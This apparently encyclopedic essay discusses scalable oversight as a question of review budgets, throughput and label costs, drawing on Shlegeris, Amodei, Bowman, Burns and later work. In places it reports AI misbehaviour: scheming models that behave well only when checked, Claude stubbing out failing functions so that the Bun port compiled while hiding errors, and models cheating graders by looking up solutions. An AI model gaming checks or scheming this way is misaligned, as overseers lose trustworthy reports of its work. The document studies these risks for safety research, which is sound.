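# Buck Shlegeris on scalable oversight as a quantitative problem

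## Two ways of stating the oversight problem

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how to judge whether an AI's actions are good, using methods that keep working as the AI becomes more capable. An action here is any output that someone may need to judge, such as an answer to a question or a change to software. Researchers disagree about whether judging is hard because people lack the ability to do it or only because they lack the time.

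Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of the AI safety group Redwood Research, published a short post titled *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, on July 6, 2024. In it, he argued for paying more attention to time. He noted at the top that many of the ideas came from conversations with Ryan Greenblatt and Ansh Radhakrishnan, and that much of the post wasn't original, though he hadn't seen anyone write it up.

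Human judgement matters because developers train models on it. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers or pick the better of two, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they preferred. Nobody can rate every answer in a long training run, so developers commonly train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings people would give. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a 2023 paper from OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues call RLHF very effective as long as the raters can tell good behaviour from bad.

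Judging one action produces a label, such as a reward, a grade, or a preference between two options. A high-quality label is nearly always right but costs much more than a weak label, which is often wrong. If the labels are wrong in some consistent way, the model learns to produce whatever fooled the raters.

### The cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is the usual reference for the term "scalable oversight". It lists five research problems about accidents in machine learning, sorted by what goes wrong. Scalable oversight covers the case where the designer knows the right objective, or at least has some way of evaluating it, such as asking a human, but can't practically evaluate it often.

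Their example is a robot that cleans an office. What its designers really want to maximise is something like how happy the user would be with the work after a few hours of looking at it in detail. Nobody has a few hours to spare for every training example, so training has to rely on cheaper signals: whether the user seems happy on seeing the office, whether there is visible dirt on the floor. These signals mostly agree with the careful inspection, and sometimes they don't. A robot that hides a mess under the rug does fine on visible dirt. A robot that throws out everything it finds leaves a tidy room and somebody without a phone. (Amodei and colleagues want it to treat stray cellphones differently from stray candy wrappers. Asking people whether they have lost anything would be a useful check, but the robot can't keep asking.)

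The user in this example could judge the cleaning with a few hours of attention, and lacks only the time. So Amodei and colleagues treat the problem as how best to use a "limited oversight budget", for instance by combining a few calls to the true objective with many calls to an imperfect proxy.

They made this more precise with semi-supervised reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it. In the semi-supervised version, the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes (complete runs at the task), but the researchers score it on all of them. The episodes with visible rewards may be random, or the agent may request rewards where it would learn the most from them.

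The obvious baseline is to ignore the unlabelled episodes and learn from the rest, but this is very slow. The challenge is to use the unlabelled episodes too, and to learn almost as fast as if they all had reward labels. Much of this involves finding proxies and learning when to trust them. From a few detailed human evaluations, the robot might learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts them well, and later that a check for visible dirt takes less effort and is still a useful predictor.

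The first experiment they proposed would test whether an agent shown its reward on a random 10% of episodes could learn a simple control task, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, nearly as quickly as one shown its reward every time. They thought success quite likely because the reward in such tasks is so simple. They proposed Atari games next, with the agent relying on the displayed score and only a small number of direct rewards. After that they suggested tasks like robot locomotion, where a human could supply the rewards in person if the agent learned enough from each one. A model with high sample efficiency learns a lot from each label, so it needs few of them.

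They raise the same worry about quantity in their discussion of safe exploration. They write that a human could check each risky action before the agent takes it, but that there may be too many actions to check, or the actions may come too fast for anyone to judge.

### From too expensive to too difficult

By 2022 the emphasis had moved to supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) defined scalable oversight this way in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic. They wanted supervision that stays reliable after models reach roughly human level, and they cited *Concrete Problems* for this, which is a bit of a stretch because the robot's user in that paper was never less competent than the robot.

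Stated this way, the problem was awkward to study in 2022, because no system broadly exceeded people. Bowman and colleagues used a workaround called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed the year before. Researchers choose a task on which the model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people then try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts check only at the end how well they did.

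In the trial run, participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an AI assistant they knew was unreliable. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of school and professional exam questions, and QuALITY, a reading test based on stories of about 5,000 words. People with the assistant beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points, and beat their own unaided scores by up to 36. The study was small, with 100 questions per task and results from four people on each. The team had dropped a fifth person from each group because both had outscored the model without help, so for them the model wasn't sandwiched.

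The reading test is the interesting half. Any fluent, college-educated adult can answer QuALITY questions after reading the story, which takes 15 to 30 minutes. Bowman and colleagues allowed 5. Their participants did not lack the skill to judge the answers. They lacked perhaps twenty minutes, and the researchers used the shortage of time to imitate a shortage of ability. (The exam questions are closer to the real thing, because someone who has never studied the subject gets little from staring at the question for longer.)

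Burns and colleagues took the ability problem further a year later. If a superhuman assistant wrote a million lines of extremely complicated code, people couldn't reliably judge whether it did what the user asked or was safe to run, and RLHF depends on those judgments. Burns and colleagues ask what happens if people train the strong model on flawed labels anyway.

To find out, the researchers put a weak model in the human's place. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label fresh examples, mistakes included, and trained a much larger model on those labels. Then they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done. Their measure is the share of the gap that the student closes, the performance gap recovered:

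$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{weak supervisor's score}}{\text{score with correct labels} - \text{weak supervisor's score}}$$

In a hypothetical case where the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75%, and the copy with correct labels 90%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that copied all of its supervisor's answers, including the errors, would have a PGR of 0.

The students did better than their teachers, an effect Burns and colleagues call weak-to-strong generalization. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap, and nearly 80% when the training objective also rewarded confident predictions. They attribute this to the strong model already knowing a good deal about the task, so that the labels only have to draw that knowledge out. Results were much poorer on predicting human preferences between chatbot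 answers, the task closest to RLHF itself. They concluded that plain RLHF will probably scale badly to superhuman models. They also warned that people's mistakes may differ from a small model's, and that human mistakes may be easier for future models to imitate.

This set-up has no option to pay more for a better label. The supervisor's quality is fixed, so any improvement would have to come from the student.

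### Better overseers or better students

*Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a December 2023 post by Ansh Radhakrishnan that Shlegeris and Greenblatt helped to draft, explains how the two approaches relate. Both respond to the possibility that AI systems will be more capable than the people supervising them. Scalable oversight, as Radhakrishnan uses the term, strengthens the overseer until it is again more capable than the system, as is normal in machine learning. The extra strength often comes from the system itself. In debate, for example, two AIs argue opposite sides and a human with limited time judges between them. Weak-to-strong generalization leaves the overseer weak and tries to make the stronger system generalize correctly from imperfect labels.

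Radhakrishnan wanted researchers to mix the two freely. In one of the post's examples, a human rater compares two answers, asks the model to criticise both, then records a choice and a confidence level. The critiques help the rater judge the answers. The reward model then trains only on the comparisons where the rater was confident, and has to generalize to the others.

The approaches differ over scheming, where an AI deliberately behaves well while it expects to be checked so that it can pursue other goals later. In Radhakrishnan's proposed test for this case, a red team supplies copies of the model that try to undermine a method, and a blue team must get good results from the method anyway. The post admits that it is unclear how anyone could become confident that weak-to-strong techniques work on a scheming model, though it does not treat this as fatal. These techniques rely on good behaviour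 carrying over from the cases people can check to the cases they can't, but a schemer would behave well only in the cases people can check.

In January 2025 a member of the Alignment Forum compared four published definitions of scalable oversight, including Shlegeris's and the one from *Concrete Problems*. Weak-to-strong generalization looks like a kind of scalable oversight under most of them, but it is an alternative to scalable oversight under Radhakrishnan's definition.

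Papers from 2026 still differ on how to state the problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes scalable oversight as less capable systems overseeing more capable ones. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper about deploying AI agents in companies, credits the same literature with the idea that supervision is a costly resource with a budget. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) combines the two, with an overseer who faces a more capable system and has far fewer resources. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite *Concrete Problems* once for the worry that AI output will exceed human comprehension, and later for the problem of using limited human oversight effectively.

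### The missing ground truth

The strongest recent case for the ability version comes from Evan Hubinger, who leads the alignment stress-testing team at Anthropic. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 27, 2025), he argues that overseeing systems less smart than humans should not be very hard. A person reads the transcript of what the system did, fixes anything wrong and checks again. This depends on ground truth, a verdict that people can rely on. People lack that verdict when a system is smarter than they are, because it may be doing things too complex for them to follow, with flaws too subtle for them to catch. Hubinger therefore wants oversight methods that can scale without ground truth, whereas the 2016 programme aimed to make better use of a small amount of it.

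Hubinger didn't think anyone had really run into this problem yet. He wrote that people could still understand what the models of late 2025 were doing by reviewing it directly. Some transcripts were so long that help from another model was really useful, but he attributed that to the model "doing a lot of stuff" and didn't count it as a case of the hard problem. Jan Leike, also at Anthropic, used the same criterion in *Alignment is not solved*, an essay from around the same time. He wrote that alignment was still "on easy mode" while people could read and understand what the models produced.

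Hubinger thanks Shlegeris, among others, for comments, and the two don't contradict each other on the facts. They differ over which difficulty is central. Hubinger treats the long transcript that a person could work through, given enough time, as a side issue, while Shlegeris treats it as close to the main case.

Shlegeris defines scalable oversight as the problem of finding techniques that let people tell an AI's good actions from its bad ones, whether taken or only proposed, and that still work when the AI is "very smart and knowledgeable". This covers more than training, since someone may want to judge a proposed action before it happens. In the worked example in the comments under *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, an AI submits a change to a code base, and a reviewer has to rate its quality and check for anything harmful, such as a planted vulnerability.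 The reviewer has to judge how good this change is, but doesn't need to know what the best possible change would have been. The definition allows for both versions of the problem. In the ability version, no amount of the reviewer's time would produce a reliable verdict. In the cost version, enough time would, but nobody can give that much time to every action.

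## The argument from limited budgets

An AI that does useful work takes many actions, and whoever runs it probably has to judge a lot of them, so each action gets only a small share of the time and money available for judging. Shlegeris calls this share the per-action oversight budget, and it limits how subtle a problem the reviewers can catch. No project will spend everything it has on judging one action, although it could in principle.

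His next premise is that people could judge most single actions if they investigated for long enough. Hubinger later worried that some flaws might be too subtle for anyone to catch, which casts doubt on this premise. Shlegeris defends it in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, where he writes that a lot of the risk comes from early transformative models, roughly the first AI systems able to change the world on a large scale. He expects these models to be not that much smarter than humans. He finds it "pretty implausible" that a dangerous action by such a model would escape a review that used the project's whole budget, but very plausible that it would escape a review of the length people can afford.

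If all of this holds, the main use of an oversight technique is to get better judgments for the same money, or equally good ones for less. Shlegeris describes this as pushing out a frontier, the best oversight quality attainable at each cost. He agrees that judging things nobody could judge before would also be valuable, but he thinks this use is less central.

He makes one concession. Some actions may be so subtle that finding the flaw would cost more than the entire project budget, and for those it makes no difference whether people say "we can't afford to check this" or "we could never check this". A little notation shows how much room that leaves. Let $B$ be the whole budget, $N$ the number of actions, and $c$ the cost of finding the flaw in one of them. With an even split, each action gets $B/N$. Reviewers catch the flaw if $c \le B/N$, and nobody catches it if $c > B$. The argument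 is about the flaws in between:

$$\frac{B}{N} < c \le B$$

The top of this range is $N$ times the bottom, so the range widens as the AI does more.

### Twelve minutes a change

Suppose a company has $200,000 to spend on reviewing 10,000 code changes written by an AI, and its reviewers cost $100 an hour. The budget pays for 2,000 hours of review, or 12 minutes per change if split evenly. If one change contains a flaw that takes a competent reviewer 20 hours to find, the reviewers will miss it, even though any of them could have found it using 1% of the budget.

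The company could instead pick 100 changes at random and spend 20 hours on each. This takes the same 2,000 hours, and the reviewers find the flaw if they pick the flawed change, which has a probability of 1%. Even with 50 flawed changes among the 10,000, they would have only about a 40% chance of finding at least one. The 100 careful verdicts are nearly useless for stopping a particular bad change, though they might still be very useful as training labels or for estimating how often the AI goes wrong.

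Suppose next that the company gets a free automatic screen, which half the time places the flawed change among the 100 most suspicious. Spending the 20-hour reviews on those 100 raises the chance of catching the flaw from 1% to 50%, at the same cost, with the same reviewers. This is the kind of improvement Shlegeris has in mind. (An even split of the budget was never compulsory. But to split it unevenly in a useful way, someone has to know roughly where to look, and that is already a part of oversight.)

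Ranking techniques by quality per dollar doesn't work. Suppose technique A gives the reviewer a short AI-written warning, and technique B is a debate that takes a while to follow. These are invented figures for the share of flawed changes each would catch:

| Spending per change | A: short warning | B: debate |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 70% | 55% |
| $200 | 76% | 80% |
| $2,000 | 78% | 95% |

The curves cross somewhere between $20 and $200. A company with 10,000 changes to review should use the warnings, and one with the same money but only 100 changes should hold debates. Percentage points per dollar are higher for A at $20 and for B at $200. This ratio falls steadily as spending rises, so maximising it would always mean buying the shortest review available.

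Accuracy can also be a misleading measure of a reviewer's quality. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 changes contain a planted vulnerability. A reviewer who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time, while one who catches all 10 but wrongly rejects 100 harmless changes is right 99% of the time, even though the second reviewer is obviously better.

### The maze and the left turn

All of this assumes that people know what it means to judge an action. A commenter under the post questioned that assumption, asking what there is to understand about an AI's left turn in a maze apart from its plan for the whole maze.

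Someone replied with the example of the code change, and listed what its reviewer would want to understand: some parts of the code base, the tests the AI added, and what the change was supposed to do. The reviewer could also read the full record of the AI's work on it. The commenter then tried restating the post's claim in terms of subproblems, so that people would eventually understand any particular subproblem and its solution. The reply was no, because a judge only has to know how good the given answer is. (A reviewer can see that a change makes a page load twice as fast without knowing whether a cleverer change would have made it three times as fast.)

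This makes the premise about human judgement easier to believe and affects how much judging is needed. In the maze, according to another reply, it is probably fine to judge only where the AI ends up and how fast or costly the route was. Nobody cares about the particular turns, and harmful side effects are very unlikely unless the AI is extremely intelligent. One judgement can therefore cover a hundred turns, but only if bad steps show up in the result. Checking whether a new feature works doesn't reveal a planted vulnerability, so the commenters' example for code included checks along the way. If a trusted model finds some code suspicious, a person may want to read it before the AI runs it, even inside a sandbox meant to contain any damage.

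### Half a million lines of Bun

In May 2026 Anthropic's Claude translated Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the work in detail. Jarred Sumner created Bun and now works at Anthropic, which owns it. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, and the port took 11 days, with one engineer supervising up to 64 copies of Claude at a time. Assuming ten-hour days, the engineer had about 0.7 seconds for each line of the original, or less than half a second for each of the roughly one million lines of new code.

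Bun's existing tests did most of the checking. They are written in a third language, so they worked on both the old and new versions. They make more than a million checks of the program's behaviour on each of the main platforms, and Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests. The Rust compiler, which rejects code that breaks the language's rules, produced about 16,000 errors at one stage, and the agents used them as a to-do list. At least two other copies of Claude also reviewed the work of each agent writing code. The reviewers saw the change but not the writer's reasoning, and their instructions told them to assume that the code was wrong. In one case they caught a change that compiled and looked plausible but would have freed the same memory twice.

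Sumner spent most of his own time supervising this process. He checked that the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies and that the tests were really running, and he read a lot of the code side by side with the original. When something went wrong, he changed the instructions and left the agents to fix the code. At one point Claude interpreted the goal of getting everything to compile as permission to replace the functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, which compiled but hid the errors. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

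The port is known to have broken 19 things that used to work, and the team has fixed them all. Most of these bugs came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line of Zig ran a check and updated a list in the same step. The matching line of Rust does this in test builds, but the compiler removes it from the version users get, so the list stopped updating. The Rust line would have looked like a faithful translation to someone comparing the two, so one more test on the released version would have helped more than more human reading.

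The Bun port supports the claim about numbers. Sumner could understand the code he looked at, but there was far too much of it. It was also a favourable case, because the old program defined what the new one should do, a large set of tests already existed, and, as far as the account shows, nobody was trying to slip something past him. A vulnerability triggered only by an unusual input can pass a million checks that never supply that input. After the merge, the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and set up continuous fuzzing, which feeds a program huge amounts of generated input to see what breaks. By July, 100 billion fuzzing runs had led to around 15 proposed fixes, which people then reviewed.

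The AI work cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

### Too few labels, or too late

According to Shlegeris, oversight of a given quality can still fall short if its throughput is too low to produce enough labels within the budget, or if its latency is so high that the labels arrive too late.

Shlegeris gives two reasons to care about latency. First, if people review potentially catastrophic actions before they happen, the AI agents may have to wait for the verdict, and slow reviews make them substantially less efficient. Second, in online training, a model learns from verdicts on its recent actions while it keeps acting. This works worse when verdicts are slow, because the model has changed by the time they arrive.

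Hiring more reviewers increases throughput much more than it reduces latency. In the hypothetical company, 100 reviewers working in parallel could finish 100 long reviews in 20 working hours, but each change would still wait 20 hours for a verdict. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines of the Bun port per minute. At that speed, it would write more than 1.5 million lines in 20 hours, about one and a half times the size of the new Bun. The agents would have to either stop or keep building on a change that nobody had judged.

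Shlegeris expects future oversight to resemble developing jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to break its own rules. Researchers can develop jailbreaks, but each one takes quite a while, so they can't quickly test a fresh batch of the model's actions after each change to it. He wants people to picture future researchers as able to produce a few labels themselves, slowly and at great expense, rather than none.

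### Seventeen million lines in three minutes

The premise that dangerous models won't be much smarter than humans looks less plausible than it did in 2024. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns where the zeta function equals zero, had been open since 1859. If the effort needed to judge an action simply rose with the ability needed to produce it, this proof should have been one of the hardest actions anyone has ever had to judge.

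It took about a day. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there was no paper to read, only a four-page note and source code for Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs in enough detail that a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the 17-million-line proof on November 21 (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Someone reading one line per second would need about 4,700 hours, more than twice what the invented company has for all its reviews, and checking the lines would take longer. According to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), one checking program accepted the full proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another, written independently, took just under 28 minutes on 80.

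What people had to read was the statement, which in ordinary notation is roughly

$$\zeta(s) = 0,\quad s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\},\quad s \neq 1 \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

for every complex number $s$. This version of the statement, and the definition of $\zeta$ behind it, were already in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics, where experts had gone over the statement carefully. Two separate tools then confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly this.

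Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, describes such a division of labour, in which the machine checks the long proof and the human checks the short statement, as scalable oversight. Until recently this took too much human work to be worthwhile, because people had to write the formal proof themselves. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, estimates that the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took roughly 20 years of human work. In 2026 Anthropic had dozens of Claude agents write a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and they finished its 13 million lines in 11 days. When AI writes the formal proof, people can get much better oversight for the same amount of their own effort.

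How hard an AI's work is to check doesn't depend only on how capable the AI is. Human engineers could have ported Bun, but the result was still far too long for anyone to read properly. The budget argument can also hold for AI systems that are much better than people at something, provided that finding a flaw in their work stays within the total budget, as it clearly does for formal proofs.

There are two qualifications even in mathematics. One is that the statement has to be the right one. The post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the mathematics blog Xena, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean accepts as a well-formed statement and that is false, because the author left zero among the allowed numbers. Anyone who knows Lean would spot that. But a recent formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, rests on more than 10,000 lines of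 new code. For the classification of finite simple groups, around 5,600 lines of definitions matter, and the blogger hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. Of 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that didn't even state the main result. (OpenAI never said it did.)

The checker also has to work. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026, and that some people feared an agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof. He hadn't seen one do so unless someone asked it to. Still, he wrote a checker that comes with its own proof that it can't accept a false statement. This is the checker that needed only 3 minutes and 15 seconds. Soundness matters a lot for oversight because a sound checker rejects a false proof whatever its author intended,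 which a set of tests doesn't guarantee.

### Work without a proof checker

Miranda thinks that most of what people care about, including love, can be expressed mathematically, and that a lot of oversight would therefore consist of asking the right question. This seems much too optimistic. The method takes little effort when someone can write down what counts as correct in far fewer words than the work itself, and nobody knows how to do that for most work.

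Some software, such as an encryption algorithm, has an exact definition to compare the code with. Lean FRO, the nonprofit that coordinates Lean's development, lists a July 2026 report from Microsoft on using Lean to verify cryptographic code already in production. Bun had a looser standard, an old program and a million checks, and 19 mistakes got through. A request to add a feature without making the product worse has no definition beyond what reviewers would say after examining the result closely, so the company again has to pay them $100 an hour.

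The same thing happens within mathematics when there is no formal proof. OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers, and about 55% of them had no Lean code. Three of those have already been retracted because of a sign error. Checking the rest takes a mathematician's time, and one mathematician who asked around after the release reported in *Disarming the AI Bomb* (2026) that most colleagues were in no particular rush to read them.

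## How many labels, and how expensive

The fewer training examples a model needs, the more a developer can spend on judging each one. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Shlegeris therefore treats the sample efficiency of very powerful models as an extremely important unknown. If larger models learn more from each label, developers might do best to train early transformative models on many fewer and much more expensive labels than they used in 2024, a possibility he thinks people often neglect.

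Suppose a developer has trained a model from human feedback on short inputs and now wants it to do well on inputs too long for people to read many of them. A forum commenter in 2024 found it plausible that about 1,000 samples would be enough. A budget of $2,000,000 would then allow $2,000 per sample, or perhaps 10 hours of an experienced software engineer's time. The same budget would buy three minutes per sample if there were 200,000 samples. Ten hours might be enough to judge a long input well without any fancy oversight technique, though the commenter expected people to get help from another model anyway and doubted that anyone had started labelling like this.

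The commenter also sketched a mixed approach, in which a reward model would train on hundreds of thousands of weak labels, then on 1,000 very good ones to learn to predict where the weak labels go wrong. If 100 skilled employees each spent five days per good label, they would finish all 1,000 in 50 days.

Another commenter took the idea to its limit and imagined an AI that learns as efficiently as a child. A company raising a virtual copy of the five-year-old John von Neumann could afford a hundred teachers for one pupil. (They would still be in trouble once he started giving advice that they couldn't check.)

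### Ten-cent labels and one-dollar labels

Three months after Shlegeris's post, Mallen and Belrose (2024) adopted its framing and measured the trade-off in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. They assigned notional costs of $1 to a high-quality label and $0.10 to a weak one. The real labels they had in mind cost far more, but mostly the ratio matters here.

Their tasks were yes-or-no versions of standard language tests. The high-quality labels were the correct answers, and the weak labels came from Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. That model had been trained on 8,000 correct answers, which are not included in the budgets. A much larger model, Llama-3 8B, trained on the weak labels and then on the high-quality ones.

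The best mix of labels depended on the budget. Averaged over five tests, weak labels alone worked best for budgets up to $64, a mixture for budgets of $256 and $512, and high-quality labels alone for budgets of $1,024 or more. Weak labels are right often enough to push the model in the right direction. After enough of them, the model has learned most of what it can from weak labels, and additional money is better spent on high-quality ones.

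Mallen and Belrose also give detailed results averaged over three of the tests. In the third column, each question came with a short prompt containing two example questions and answers.

| Budget | Accuracy | Accuracy with example prompt | Weak labels in the best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 63% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 75% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 84% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 88% | 0% |

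The last column counts labels, not dollars, which makes the mixtures look more lopsided than they are. At $257, with $n$ labels in total and 90% of them weak,

$$0.9n \times 0.10 + 0.1n \times 1 = 257 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; n \approx 1{,}353$$

This means about 1,217 weak labels for $122 and 135 high-quality ones for $135, so roughly half the money goes to each kind. The published figure of 90% weak labels is rounded, so high-quality labels could account for anywhere from about a third to nearly two-thirds of the money. At $1,025, weak labels account for only about 4% of the money.

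The example prompt raised accuracy by up to 5 percentage points at no extra labelling cost, presumably by helping the model use its existing knowledge of the task. The quality of the labels in the prompt hardly mattered, although the quality of the training labels mattered a lot. Another method was to buy high-quality labels only for the questions on which the model was least confident after training on weak labels. This gave the best result for a $257 budget, 79% accuracy, but training has to pause while someone labels those questions.

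To test the effect of model size, Mallen and Belrose switched to MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and compared three models. Even 1,024 high-quality examples did not reliably bring out Llama-3 8B's knowledge, while 256 brought out most of Llama-3 70B's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with 10 examples, the fewest that OpenAI's training service accepts. These results fit Shlegeris's conjecture but are weak evidence for it, as Mallen and Belrose acknowledge. OpenAI's service may include its own optimisations, and GPT-4o-mini kept its original output layer while the Llama models got a new one. GPT-4o-mini's earlier training may also have made exam questions especially easy for it.

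They are also results about elicitation, which means getting a model to report what it already knows. A few dozen examples can be enough to show a model that it should answer the question truthfully, but they won't teach it to find vulnerabilities if it can't already. The tasks had only two possible answers, and the tests weren't reliable enough to compare methods above 99% accuracy. Someone screening for rare sabotage would need comparisons in that range. The experiments also assume that the model isn't scheming.

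One forum commenter called the paper "a great first stab" but said the main questions were still unanswered. The commenter asked for cleaner comparisons between model sizes, labels from real people, and difficult tasks like those AI agents do, and added that AI companies might have to run these experiments because the open models of the time weren't good enough.

### Do larger models need fewer examples?

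Later work gives a clearer answer for one kind of task. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Let $L$ be the share of test problems the model gets wrong, $D$ the number of training problems, and $N$ the size of the model. Their results fit

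$$\log L = -k(N)\,\log D + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

where $K_{\max}$ and $N_0$ are constants and $E(N)$ depends only on the model's size. The number $k$ describes how quickly errors fall as data grows. To take invented values, doubling the data removes about 7% of the errors if $k$ is 0.1 and about 13% if $k$ is 0.2. Larger models had a higher $k$, so each problem taught them more. But $k$ can't rise above $K_{\max}$, and the gains from size shrank noticeably beyond 32 billion parameters. The same formula fitted a second family of models.

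Tan and colleagues also found that, for the same total amount of training, a model could go through a smaller set of problems up to 25 times without doing significantly worse. At 100 times it began to overfit. A developer who grades attempts with a program might therefore be able to buy a twenty-fifth as many problems and pay 25 times as much for each. The model makes new attempts each time it sees a problem, and the program grades them for almost nothing. A developer who needs a person to judge every attempt would still have to pay for just as many grades, because each grade applies to only one attempt.

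The skill didn't transfer well to other fields either. The models got better at mathematics they hadn't seen, but they improved little at programming, and the larger ones got worse at logic puzzles. So a developer may have to buy separate labels for each field.

When the labels are preferences between answers, a better algorithm may help more than a bigger model. In the Google DeepMind paper *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) kept updating a model with 9 billion parameters as the labels came in. Their method chooses which answers to compare based on how uncertain the reward model is. It needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match a standard method with 200,000, so a developer with a fixed budget could pay ten times as much for each comparison. They expect the advantage to reach 1,000-fold at a million labels, but this extrapolates from experiments with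 200,000 prompts.

A model trained on real human choices stood in for the humans in this experiment, and it answered immediately. The method processes comparisons in batches of 64, so 20,000 comparisons take a little over 300 rounds. If experts needed 10 hours for each comparison, the run would take about 130 days, even with 64 of them working in parallel around the clock. At $2,000 a label, the labels would cost $40 million. Using ten times fewer labels is a big improvement, but 20,000 is still far more than the 1,000 in the forum comment.

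Larger models also use more computing power for each attempt. Wilhelm and Kao (2026) point out in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* that with a fixed amount of computing, a larger model gets fewer attempts and fewer updates. A model used as a grader takes up some of that computing too. In the best runs graded by simple rules, about 72% of the computing went to updating the model, compared with about 44% when a second model graded the reasoning. The experiments used small models on mathematics problems, but the trade-off should be general, and the money a developer saves on labels can end up being spent on chips.

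Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* gives a reason for expecting reinforcement learning to stay hungry for data. A model learning to predict text gets something to learn from at every token (a word or part of one). A model training on checkable tasks may have to write thousands or even millions of tokens before it finds out how it did. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, and less when the result is predictable. For a model that passes with probability $p$, the average is

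$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is only about 0.14 bits at a pass rate of 2%. An expert who spends ten hours on an attempt and then writes "fail" has mostly wasted the ten hours. A detailed critique could contain far more information, so expensive labels make more sense if the training method can use the critique as well as the verdict.

### What experts cost

The hourly rates in the 2024 arithmetic were realistic. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertise up to $400 an hour for lawyers to teach and grade models. At that rate, $2,000 buys five hours. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists platform offers of $24 to $300 an hour for work in law, medicine and finance on December 4, 2026. These are advertised rates, and actual pay may differ.

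Much of this work is writing ideal answers and grading criteria rather than judging individual answers. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article about people who train AI after losing work to it, follows a former content marketer it calls Katya. On her first project, several hundred people wrote questions that users might ask, then ideal answers, then detailed criteria for what made an answer ideal. Each task took hours. A program can check whether code runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write one.

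Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business for the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, say that companies buy training tasks, each made up of a prompt and a grader. The grader is usually automatic. It might run tests on the model's code, or have another model score an answer against a list of criteria. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and $20,000 is possible but rare. The simulated environment in which the AI works can cost extra. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the AI industry, says that a copy of a website, for example, costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds.

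### Paying once for the grader

A task at $2,000 sounds just like the $2,000 label, but it buys something different. A label judges one action, while a grader can judge every attempt that the model makes at the task. If building the task costs $F$, running the grader costs $v$ each time, and the model makes $n$ attempts, then

$$\text{cost per judged attempt} = \frac{F}{n} + v$$

A $2,000 task used for 64 attempts in each of five training runs costs $6.25 per attempt, plus the running cost. If a person would charge $50 to judge one attempt and the grader runs for almost nothing, the grader recoups the $2,000 after 40 attempts. So a developer can spend days of expert time on a task and still pay very little per action.

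A grader with a loophole gives a wrong label every time the model uses it, whereas a tired reviewer who passes one bad answer produces only one wrong label. The people Barber and Denain interviewed named robustness against this as the most important sign of quality. Models have cheated by looking up the solution, or by finding the corrected code in a later version of the project. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to check a grader for such loopholes. Building a grader therefore still requires some of the human judgement it was supposed to replace.

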